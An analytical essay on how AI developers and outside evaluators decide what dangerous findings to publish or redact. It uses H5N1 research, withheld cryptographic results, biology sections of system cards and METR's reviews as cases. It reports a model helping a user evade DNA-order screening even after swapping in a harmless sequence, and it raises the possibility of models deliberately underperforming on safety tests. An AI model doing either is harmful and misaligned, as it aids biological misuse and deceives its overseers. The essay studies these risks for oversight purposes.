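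In Bostrom's terms, the exact steps for opening the hotel safe are a data hazard. The bare fact that someone can open it without the code is an idea hazard, because a clever thief who knows this may work out how. An article about thefts from hotel safes could be an attention hazard, even if locksmiths have known the trick for years. A developer that deletes the steps of an attack but reports that the attack works removes only the data hazard.

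Deletion can also backfire, because an adversary who notices it may conclude that the hidden idea is valuable and put more effort into pursuing it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

The main objection to withholding is that secrecy keeps information from defenders and hides mistakes. Bostrom quotes Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that people with access to secrets gain status and power from them, and so tend to see publication as a threat to national security. Kantrowitz thought that openness, at least in peacetime, would make a country stronger even in purely military terms. Bostrom adds that restrictions on information have often served special interests. Researchers have the opposite bias, since they are likely to think their own field deserves promotion. Bostrom suggests that less prejudiced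 outsiders could help decide which research to promote. The same reasoning applies to an AI developer deciding whether a damaging finding about its own model is too dangerous to publish.

Bostrom does not try to work out how common these hazards are or how they compare with the benefits of information.

### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

Virology provides the best-documented precedent. H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but by February 2013 it had killed 364 of the 615 people with infections confirmed by the World Health Organization, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*. In 2011, two research teams with US government funding altered the virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam sent its paper to *Science*,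 and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin sent its paper to *Nature*. The results suggested that H5N1 might one day evolve naturally to cause a pandemic, but they might also have shown someone how to cause one deliberately.

The US government asked the NSABB for advice, though the board had no legal power over the journals (Epstein 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). In December 2011, all 23 members voted to recommend removing key parts of both papers (Holtcamp 2012, *One Study, Two Paths*). The board was willing to accept an idea hazard to avoid a data hazard, so it wanted the journals to print the general conclusions, which would show health officials that the threat was real, but not the methods that would let others repeat the experiments. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, its main reason was that the likely benefits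 for treatments, vaccines and bird monitoring did not justify the security risk. In 2005, the same board had quickly supported publishing work that recreated the 1918 flu virus (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye 2014, *Restricted Science*).

Both journals agreed to the cuts if the US government would set up a way to share the missing details with scientists who needed them. *Science* asked for a "written, transparent plan" that would cover all responsible scientists who requested the details for their work. No such plan ever took effect, for several reasons:

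- Nobody would run it. Ken Berns, a member of the board, told Holtcamp that there was no good international mechanism for passing on the details and that no agency was willing to take the job.
- It could have damaged cooperation on flu. Under a WHO agreement, countries that supply virus samples are supposed to share in the benefits of the research. Some might have stopped sending samples if the United States had kept the results from them.
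- Withholding the papers brought export law into play. US rules exempt basic research from export controls because scientists ordinarily publish it openly. While publication was on hold, both US and Dutch controls applied. Even the foreign experts at the board's next meeting needed special licences to read the new drafts, and they had to hand back their paper copies afterwards, according to WGBH's *bird flu studies mired in export control law limbo* (2012).

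In February 2012 a WHO meeting of 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. The teams revised their papers, and the board met again on 29 and 30 March. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

The majority had concluded that neither revised paper would let someone do serious harm in the near term, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly deadly and able to spread through the air between ferrets. They thought the data might help health officials monitor wild viruses and choose vaccines, and they feared that redaction would undermine international cooperation. Much of the six dissenters' disagreement with them was about what one experiment had shown, since the dissenters thought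 that Fouchier's virus did appear to have both properties. They also doubted that the data would help soon, because existing monitoring could not detect a dangerous new strain in real time, and they warned that watching for these mutations might distract officials from more important ones.

The majority still accepted redaction in principle. They recommended leaving out any further information that would let someone build a virus with both properties, and the whole board continued to see a critical need for a way to share sensitive results with selected people.

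Outsiders can't tell how far the board changed its mind because it had revised its view of the danger, and how far because its redaction plan was unworkable. The members had seen unpublished data about the virus in the wild and heard a classified briefing, but the Congressional Research Service notes that they never stated how much weight each factor carried. Berns gave a more practical explanation, that "they couldn't make redaction work".

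*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May 2012, and *Science* later published Fouchier's. *Nature*'s editors decided not to consider removing key details from any paper in future, or limiting access to selected readers. The US government's research agency had not known that the results could be misused until the teams submitted their papers. The government later moved its checks earlier, and Epstein describes a series of policies that require agencies to review risky experiments before funding them.

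AI developers have an advantage over the virologists because they already have channels to government institutes. But those channels may not reach a hospital or a researcher in another country who needs the information, and the H5N1 plan failed because of problems with that kind of sharing.

### What STREAM asks developers to print

Each time developers release a powerful AI model, they must decide how much to publish about its chemistry and biology tests. The STREAM reporting checklist, whose first version has 28 criteria, is an attempt to settle that question in advance. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society, and changed or dropped requirements that biosecurity experts and others considered too sensitive.

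| Subject | Criteria | Examples of what the developer should print |
|---|---|---|
| The threat | 3 | Who might misuse the model and how; a sample question and answer |
| The test and its grading | 9 | The number of questions; how often human graders agreed; whether anyone compared an AI grader with people |
| Getting the model to do its best | 3 | The version, the active safeguards and the prompting techniques |
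| The model's results | 3 | Average or best scores, the number of runs and the uncertainty |
| Comparison with people | 5 | Who took the test and how they scored, or why nobody did |
| Interpretation | 5 | What would prove the conclusion wrong; how long staff had to study the results before release; any notable disagreements |

A report gets one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for meeting it partly. No single test has to meet all 28, since three apply only if people took the test for comparison and two only if they didn't. (*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applies the checklist to three reports from spring 2025.)

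Most of these items would be little use to an attacker. The sample question is an exception, and McCaslin and colleagues let developers black out large parts of it if readers can still see how complex the task is. In their invented example, the developer blacks out the pathogen's name and everything specific to it, and replaces the procedure with a note that the answer had four steps and ran to about 600 words. The developer adds that the question was in the 54th percentile for difficulty and needed a typical level of technical detail. Readers can't check the answer, but they learn that the test asked for a long expert procedure rather than a textbook definition.

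A developer loses no points for withholding other details that are too sensitive to publish if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and says so in the report. That body must provide a statement about what it received. McCaslin and colleagues give three examples of information too dangerous to publish: how to acquire chemical or biological weapons, how to carry out critical steps of an attack, and little-known facts about particular pathogens.

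This is much better than omitting details without saying so, but the developer decides what is sensitive, and the exemption covers proprietary methods as well as hazards, so readers may not know why a detail was redacted. As with METR's reviews, the statement's value also depends on what the outsider did. "We received the full question set" confirms very little, while "we read all the questions and agree that they are as hard as the developer claims" would replace some of the missing evidence.

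STREAM applies to tests with a fixed set of questions. McCaslin and colleagues expect many of its criteria to matter for red teaming too, but warn that they are not sufficient for it. The criteria cover only how a test is reported, so a developer could get full marks for clearly describing a bad test, though the description would let readers see that the test was bad.

### The cryptographic findings of 2026

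Anthropic has published some of its findings about cryptography and withheld others. In July 2026, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publication carried little risk.

Outsiders could also check the results, though some more easily than others. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that the attack on HAWK takes only a few hours against a weakened version of the scheme, so anyone with the code can see whether it recovers the secret keys. The attack on AES is a subtler speed-up. A computer-checked proof can help confirm it, but human experts still have to judge whether the theorem is stated correctly.

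On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. In the statement, they also do not name the weak systems or indicate how much easier they are to break.

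The companies did publish what defenders most need to know, which is what to switch to. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years ahead of their earlier schedule. A bank can make the same switch without knowing how the attacks work. The case for withholding the methods is strong because the potential harm is enormous and the methods would add little to the bank's defences.

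Readers still have to take a lot on trust. The companies write that they reported the weaknesses promptly, but nobody can check this without the dates. They also write that there is no immediate threat to the public. US authorities, who had received the companies' reports, likewise saw no immediate and widespread threat. But outside cryptographers can't test that judgment, and it matters to anyone deciding how quickly to replace expensive systems. (A cryptographic proof might let the companies show that an attack works without revealing the method.)

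The silence before the joint statement also did harm. On 28 November, *Cryptography in the Age of AI* (Cook, 2026) discussed speculation that AI companies were withholding results too dangerous to publish, and gave a reason to doubt it. A week later, the companies confirmed that they were withholding some. By then, a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). Bostrom notes that when partial information creates the danger, the best response may be to provide more information, and the joint statement seems to have been an attempt to do so.

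*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), published the day before the statement, argues for disclosing threats carefully without slowing research. Shafi Goldwasser won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. She considers it essential to disclose threats to working systems responsibly, particularly when people need time to assess and fix them. But she also credits much of cryptography's strength to decades of open inquiry, peer review and attempts to break it. She adds that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same mathematical discoveries, because nobody can assume that these will stay inside one country or a few AI companies.

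That last point also limits how long secrecy can be useful. If adversaries will find the weaknesses anyway, withholding the methods only allows time to replace the vulnerable systems. This supports withholding them during the replacement but is a weak argument for permanent secrecy. Green, quoted in Willison (2026), sees the timing as fortunate because the world is already moving to new kinds of cryptography, and AI models are learning to attack the candidates while people are still choosing between them.

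### Restraint, publication and the facts in dispute

An advantage of withholding a method is that the developer can still publish it later, whereas publication can't be undone. When the possible harm is very large, delaying useful knowledge for a year may be worthwhile to avoid a small chance of a permanent mistake. The people best placed to defend themselves can often get what they need privately or, as with the cryptographic findings, from general advice.

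Those who favour publication reply that nobody can list in advance everyone who needs a detail. In the H5N1 case, the people who needed the details included health officials in countries where the virus was circulating, and the US government never found a way to reach them. Readers outside a small vetted group also find errors that the group misses. Bostrom thinks perhaps the best reason for uncompromising openness is itself an information hazard: the habit of truthful reporting may not survive if researchers allow convenient exceptions. Redaction may also protect less than it used to, because attackers who can use AI models to work out a flaw from its patch may be able to fill in other kinds of gap.

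Several of these disagreements are about facts that people could investigate. Further experiments could have shown whether Fouchier's virus was as deadly as the six dissenters believed. Researchers can measure how much an AI model's answer adds by giving the same task to people with the model and to people with only ordinary tools, such as a search engine. McCaslin and colleagues call this a human uplift study. Anthropic and OpenAI could help show how soon others would make the same discovery by disclosing whether they had found the same weaknesses, since two independent discoveries within months would suggest that a third will come soon. Whether defenders would use a detail, and whether a scheme for sharing it could work, are questions about particular institutions and laws.

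The chance of a catastrophe is also a factual matter, but it is much harder to settle. Suppose publishing a virology paper in full would save 100 lives through better monitoring, and a pandemic that the paper helped someone start would kill 10 million people. Publication saves lives on average only if it raises the chance of such a pandemic by less than 1 in 100,000. An expert who puts the increase at 1 in a million should vote to publish, and one who puts it at 1 in 10,000 should vote against. The Congressional Research Service found that experts on H5N1 disagreed largely about probabilities of this kind, and that there was no generally accepted way to calculate them.

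Two experts who agreed on every number could still vote differently, because one might refuse to accept any avoidable risk of a pandemic, even to save 100 lives. They might also disagree about whether the researchers, or the company that built the model, should be the ones to decide.

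## What AI system cards say about results they withhold

The company that built the model usually decides how much to publish in the system card. Biology is a good subject for comparing cards because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all test their models for dangerous biological abilities and have reasons to withhold some details.

### What the newest cards print about biology

Before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to try to draw dangerous ideas out of a "railfree" version of the model, one without its safeguards. OpenAI withheld the findings because publishing them "could itself pose a safety risk by drawing attention to harmful biological insights". It instead published a conclusion from the experts' internal report, in which they wrote that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation" and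 "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or new threats. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reprints the passage.

Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2 eight days earlier. Its system card describes an exercise in which people used the model for a research task about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare-earth metals. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results.

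| Field | Anthropic's research exercise | OpenAI's search for threat ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Mythos 5.2, which has looser biology safeguards than the public Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards |
| Testers | 16 participants for each task, including phage experts | Two experts in pandemic science |
| Time | 16 hours | Not stated |
| Comparison with people | Graders' estimate of 15 working days without the model | None stated |
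| Denominator | 16 participants for each task | Number of prompts not stated |
| Result | No report above 3 out of 10 for feasibility | A two-sentence verdict |
| Threshold | Second biology threshold (CB-2) not reached | None stated for this exercise |
| Examples | General types of mistake, such as citing papers of little relevance | None |

According to Anthropic, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the older Claude Opus 5.5. Since 16 hours is two working days, the model seems to make such work about seven times faster. But the participants worked in teams, so the speedup depends on whether the 15 days are one person's time or a whole team's. The two estimates also concern different reports, so people with the newer model may have attempted more.

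Thirteen of the 16 phage participants and 14 of the 16 in the rare-earth task thought they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. Their opinions are weaker evidence than results from a group that worked without it. Anthropic's earlier card for Claude Mythos Preview covers two uplift trials, which measure how much better people do with a model. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of that card, average scores in the virology trial ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for an agentic setup of the model.

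The feasibility scores are the most reassuring part of the Mythos 5.2 results. Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards regularly, agrees with Anthropic that the model falls short of CB-2, but asks what score would have crossed the threshold. Without that number, readers can't tell whether a score of 3 fell just short of a threshold of 4 or well short of a threshold of 9. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, also includes an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes to the company's safety policy, so anyone comparing cards from different months has to check which threshold applied.

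In another test, Sequitur Research, an outside tester, had GPT-6.2 Astra modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory and check its own results. OpenAI writes that it does "not yet have an indicative threshold" for worrying uplift. Readers can learn how well the model did, but neither they nor OpenAI can say which score would have been worrying.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) spends about five pages on whether the model reaches Google's critical capability levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and about one page on outside tests of the same subject. It also examines whether the model recognized tests and deliberately underperformed, a possibility that weakens any reassuring result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, has the same worry about GPT-6.2 Astra. That model's scores on some biology tests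 fell slightly, but the worry comes more from a general concern about deliberate underperformance than from those scores.

### What OpenAI's verdict supports

According to OpenAI's passage, two qualified people tried a model without safeguards and were unimpressed by its ideas for new threats. This is some evidence that a beginner could not get a new kind of weapon just by asking. It is much weaker evidence about skilled attackers, because OpenAI told the experts to use minimal, open-ended prompts, as someone with no specialized knowledge might when looking for a project.

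"Struggles" is also consistent with occasional success. If the experts collected 200 ideas and thought 198 useless, the word would be fair, but an attacker needs only one good idea. OpenAI could have published the number of ideas and the number that worried the experts without drawing attention to any particular biological insight.

OpenAI asked the experts to look for sensitive, non-public information about existing threats as well as new ones. The two quoted sentences concern creativity and new scenarios, so readers cannot tell from them whether the model revealed such information about existing threats.

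OpenAI's reason for withholding the findings is slightly at odds with its verdict. If the model had only poor ideas, it is not obvious which harmful insights the findings would draw attention to. The passage is compatible with two innocent explanations. The experts may have described real dangers in explaining why the model's ideas would not work, or they may have found a few good ideas among many bad ones.

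A model can be weak at inventing threats and still be strong at biology. SecureBio, an outside group that tests models for biological risk, reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that an early version of the same model scored about 61 percent on a test of difficult virology questions, compared with a human expert baseline of 21.6 percent.

### Results with and without safeguards

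A model may know a great deal about viruses and still refuse every dangerous question about them. Testing it with the safeguards on measures what an ordinary user can get today, while a test with them off measures what the model could do for someone who got past them.

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), a paper by researchers at FAR.AI, argued that developers should publish safety test results from both before and after mitigations are added. It found that companies rarely tested a model both ways, and that the published results were often too vague to guide policy.

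The newest cards have separate sections on what a model can do and on its safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates tests of biological ability from its account of the safeguards. Google has one chapter on what Gemini 4 Argon could do for people who misuse it and another on its safeguards, including how well they resist attacks aimed at chemical and biological harm. Readers can measure what the safeguards prevent only if both sections use the same questions, and they don't necessarily do so.

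SecureBio did use the same questions. One of its tests asks a model to get a DNA order past the screening that manufacturers use to catch dangerous sequences. Two layers of protection can stop GPT-6.2 Astra from helping. OpenAI trains the model itself to refuse, and separate filters, called classifiers, block dangerous exchanges. SecureBio tried different combinations:

| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Trained refusals | Filters | Requests refused |
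|---|---|---|---|
| Railfree | Removed | Off | 0% |
| Early version | Present | Off | 2.1% |
| Updated version | Present | Off | 100% |
| Three versions with full safeguards | Present | On | 100% |

Every version with full safeguards refused every request throughout the assessment. If OpenAI and SecureBio had published only that result, outsiders would not have known that one of the two layers of safeguards, the model's own refusals, had almost disappeared. Earlier models had refused all such requests even without filters. SecureBio sent OpenAI its preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions of the model on 6 November.

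Suppose a jailbreak gets past the filters once in 20 tries. If the model then answers 98 percent of the requests that reach it, and 70 percent of its answers are usable, the attacker gets usable help in about 3.4 percent of tries. If the model refuses every request, the attacker gets nothing. The same jailbreak might defeat both the filters and the model's refusals, so the refusals probably add less protection than this example suggests. The model's ability also matters, and the railfree version scored 69.8 percent on this test.

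Counting refusals can miss help that could be misused. In some cases the early version swapped the dangerous DNA sequence for a harmless one and then kept helping with the evasion. SecureBio warns that such help could still work for a dangerous sequence.

Readers also need to know how many requests a refusal rate is based on. A rate of 2.1 percent could mean 1 refusal in 48 requests or 21 in 1,000. If the model later refused all 48 requests, it could still answer up to 6 percent of similar ones, at 95 percent confidence. If it refused all 1,000, the limit would be 0.3 percent. SecureBio publishes its complete results and methods in a longer technical report, so readers do not have to guess the number of requests.

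When SecureBio scores a model's knowledge, it leaves out the questions the model refused. If a model refuses 90 of 100 questions and gets 6 of the other 10 right, its score is 60 percent, though a user would have received only six correct answers. SecureBio says plainly that these scores do not describe the help available to the public, but someone who saw the 61 percent figure in a headline could easily think they did.

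Anthropic's product names add to the confusion. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes two models that differ only in their safeguards, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did. An accurate result for Mythos's ability may therefore mislead readers about what most customers can get from the model.

### Scores for completeness

Several groups have tried to measure how much developers publish. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), only one of the seven companies checked in July 2025, Anthropic, had reported a trial of people working with and without its models. In that trial, groups of 8 to 10 people spent up to two days drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against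 a detailed rubric. This short description covers most of what a reader needs to judge the design.

The December 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, including what the companies disclose about their training data, computing power and users. The average score was about 40, down from 58 in 2024, although the researchers changed some of the indicators in between. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Most of the indicators don't concern dangerous abilities, so a company could score well even if it published only one sentence about biology.

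The STREAM checklist is closer to the subject, but the published assessment that used it covers only three reports, all on models from spring 2025. The scoring also weights every criterion equally. A report that met 25 of the 28 criteria would look nearly complete even if it didn't state which safeguards were active, how large the statistical uncertainty was, or what result would have proved the conclusion wrong.

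SecureBio's technical report compares its own work on GPT-6.2 Astra with AEF-1, a standard for independent assessments. Because SecureBio is assessing itself, the comparison is mainly useful for showing readers where to look for gaps.

### Who writes the summary

Developers have good reasons to summarize. Some findings are dangerous, and a full transcript of two pandemic experts discussing new threats probably would be. Publication can also spoil a test. For a test called Bio-Probe, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and asked the model to predict which hypotheses the experiments would support. If OpenAI published the experiments, later models could learn the answers, and the academics would lose control of their unpublished work. OpenAI does publish the number of results and academics, so readers can see that the test is small and that each academic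 supplied three results on average.

Short schedules also limit what a card can include. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings four days after getting access to GPT-6.2 Astra, and its final report four days before the public release. A company on that schedule can't prepare safe, detailed versions of every finding before release, though it could add them to the card later.

The company writing the summary has a conflict of interest because it also gains from releasing the model. OpenAI describes the sentences it quoted as the experts' overall verdict. It may have chosen them fairly, but only people inside the testing group can compare them with the rest of the internal report. A company could mislead readers without lying by quoting the most reassuring accurate sentence in the report. Mowshowitz makes a related complaint about Anthropic's decisions on thresholds, calling them "a function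 of vibes" because the company gathers a lot of data and then decides whether the total is enough. Mowshowitz still thinks that most of the decisions are good.

Companies publish some bad news about themselves. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had become less resistant to jailbreaks and that it adjusted the model's refusals in response. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in its card for the Claude 5.1 models. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a 2025 product, as highly capable in biology although the company lacked "definitive evidence" that the product had reached that level. These disclosures make it hard to dismiss system cards as advertising, but they are weaker evidence about any particular omission, because a company can disclose some bad news and withhold more serious findings.

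OpenAI could easily reduce the suspicion by asking the two experts to sign the published summary and state whether they consider it a fair account of their report, much as penetration testers sign an attestation letter.

### "Experts found no significant uplift"

Suppose a system card's only sentence about a test is "Experts found no significant uplift." Almost every word of that claim needs a supporting fact that would be harmless to publish.

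| Wording | What a reader can't tell | A harmless fact that would help |
|---|---|---|
| "Experts" | How many there were, what they knew and who paid them | "Three virologists, paid by the company" |
| "found" | Whether they measured something or gave an opinion, and whether they agreed | "They graded plans without knowing who had used the model; one disagreed about two plans" |
| "no significant" | Whether the effect was small or the trial was | The number of people and successes in each group |
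| "uplift" | What the comparison was | "The other group had a search engine and the same 16 hours" |
| (Not mentioned) | Which model they tested | "The release version, with safeguards removed" |

The word "significant" can mislead readers most. In everyday English, "no significant uplift" means that the model made little difference, but in statistics it means only that the trial could not rule out chance. Suppose 5 of 10 people who use the model produce a workable plan, compared with 2 of 10 who do not use it. The success rate is more than twice as high with the model, but Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples, gives a p-value of 0.35, far above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The 95 percent confidence interval for the model's effect on the success rate runs from a decrease of 11 percentage points to an increase of 60.

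A trial that small would usually miss even a large effect. If the model raised people's chance of success from 20 to 50 percent, the trial would produce a significant result only about 13 percent of the time and "no significant uplift" the other 87 percent. If the model were useless, the result would be "no significant uplift" about 99 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio is 87/99, or 0.88, so a reader who thought the two possibilities equally likely should now put the chance that the model helps at 47 percent instead of 50.

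The trial would need about 45 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that effect. Grading plans on a scale can detect an effect with fewer people than grading them pass or fail, so Anthropic's groups of 8 to 10 in 2025 were not necessarily too small to be useful.

With the missing facts restored, the sentence might become:

> We gave 45 biology graduates the release version of the model without its safeguards, and 45 others a search engine. Everyone had 16 hours to plan the same task. We paid three virologists to grade the plans without knowing which group had written them. They passed 10 plans from the first group and 9 from the second. We had decided beforehand to treat a gain of 20 percentage points as a warning. One virologist thought two of the failed plans should have passed.

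This names no organism, technique or step. A reader can calculate that the 95 percent interval for the gain is about −15 to +19 percentage points, with the upper end just short of the company's warning level. A reader can also calculate that if the two disputed plans had passed, and both came from people with the model, the gap would grow from one plan to three and the upper end would rise above 20 points.

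Even a well-described result of this kind can go out of date quickly. In 2025, Active Site ran a laboratory study in which AI models did not give novices a measurable advantage. One explanation was tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people pick up only by doing the work. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reexamined the participants' transcripts and found that the models had often given wrong advice. In one example, a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong assembly method, while a 2026 model got both right.

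A better model might not have helped the novices much if they failed only because they lacked practical skill, but if bad advice was part of the reason, the result may not hold for newer models. A developer that can't publish its transcripts could still publish the share of the model's advice that experts judged wrong, which would give readers some idea of whether to expect the same result from the next model.

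## How companies redact the reports of outside evaluators

An outside evaluator can write its own report, but the developer controls access to its unreleased models, staff and internal data, and usually grants that access on condition that some information stays private. METR, the nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, has described the terms of its access in enough detail for readers to compare them across reports.

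### METR's terms from 2025 to 2026

After METR published its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR said in an online discussion that the public version left out details of an "assurance checklist" (questions a company answers to confirm the assumptions behind an evaluation), some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. Sato added that none of these cuts had affected METR's conclusions. The three-line list gives readers a good idea of what they are missing.

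In October 2025, Anthropic asked METR to judge its redactions in public. Anthropic had written a report arguing that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR read both the full and the public versions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) applies four criteria to the cuts:

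| Criterion | Question | METR's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What did the company remove, and how much? | Fairly small cuts about training methods, the filtering of training data, differences between models and the status of internal research |
| Justification | Are the company's public reasons sound? | Yes. The cuts prevent misuse or protect commercially sensitive information |
| Balance | Do the cuts weigh the company's legitimate interests fairly against the public's interest in transparency? | Yes. Publishing the material would have done little for transparency or safety, or made things worse |
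| Materiality | Does the removed text bear on METR's disagreements with the report? | Only some details comparing Opus 4 and 4.1 with each other and with an older model matter to METR's assessment |

METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every cut where it occurred, so readers had some assurance that the company had not quietly changed the rest of the text.

The significant cuts concerned how Anthropic had ruled out dramatic differences in ability between the models. METR recommended summarizing the cut text, and the final version says that METR relied on an estimate from Anthropic of the increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods. It does not give the number.

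Other changes aren't marked in the published text. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 and 3. Anthropic had corrected some of the issues, which is a good result for a review, but readers can't tell from the totals which ones Anthropic corrected and which ones METR dropped.

METR applied the same criteria in March 2026 to Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR (2026), each of the five redactions had its own footnote, and Anthropic made four of the redactions to protect intellectual property.

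Two months later, METR reviewed a section of another Anthropic report, about the risk that AI models would automate research. The section had no redactions, but Anthropic had left out much of its non-public evidence when writing it, and METR did not review that choice. Unlike a redaction, evidence omitted from the start leaves no gap that an evaluator can ask about.

METR (2026) could still judge whether the published evidence was enough, and concluded that it was not. For example, Anthropic's summary of a staff survey counted one missing answer as a "no". Based on the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR published both its original review and an updated one, so this time readers could compare them.

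Also in May 2026, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which no company had the right to approve. This was an improvement on earlier agreements, which had required METR to submit some of its reports for approval.

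However, any company could withdraw silently until it approved the release of its information. Suppose ten companies join such an exercise, three of them have serious problems, and two of those three withdraw. The report would then show serious problems at one in eight companies instead of three in ten, and readers would not know that ten had started. Readers of METR's report can't rule out that a fifth company took part and withdrew.

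The companies could also redact or anonymize non-public information about themselves, and METR noted this only if it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledges that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. METR also writes that its need for good relations with the companies affected which redactions it challenged, and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A passage without a note may therefore still be missing details that METR did not consider highly relevant.

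Anthropic could edit METR's summary of its Claude Opus 5.5 evaluation for the system card, so readers of the card could not assume that the wording was entirely METR's. METR's *Updates* dates the summary to 22 September 2026.

### Evaluators inside the company

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access much like that of its own employees, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Under the terms in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't veto the team's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. These terms are close to what Charnock and colleagues had proposed for embedded assessments. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

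Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore wants evaluators to see this information and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. It also wants them to hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

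OpenAI followed in mid-November 2026. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it announced agreements with METR and three other organizations that study AI models: Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

The two sets of terms are similar, and both depend on words that a company could interpret in its own favor. Almost everything inside an AI company is confidential in the ordinary sense, and a one-sentence redaction is narrow in length even if it removes the main result. The agreed scope may matter more than the right to redact, because a company has nothing to redact about a subject the evaluator never examined. Delays also matter when companies replace their models every few months, because a report that arrives three months late may describe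 a model that few people still use.

### The assessment of November 2026

On 5 November 2026, METR published an estimate of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than before. For this risk assessment, METR studied records and interviewed staff. It did not red-team any models or ask to use the unreleased ones. The redactions are still instructive for red teaming because METR, like a red team, had to publish a conclusion that rested on a company's private information, and it was unusually explicit about how much it had to leave out.

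*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the evaluation between 12 August and 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and took no payment, although Anthropic gave them free use of its models. Anthropic could decline individual requests for information. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on this, so there was no finding to redact. Readers know about the dropped check only because METR disclosed it.

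METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a redaction statement, a notice about who could remove text, whether they did, and whether the conclusions depend on the removed text. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR shared its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions.

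On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), about Anthropic's August report. Anthropic had the same right to redact, but the statement about redactions in this review is much milder. METR writes only that it describes all the redactions that were important to its conclusions. The contrast makes both statements more informative, because readers would learn nothing from "no important redactions" if evaluators wrote it every time.

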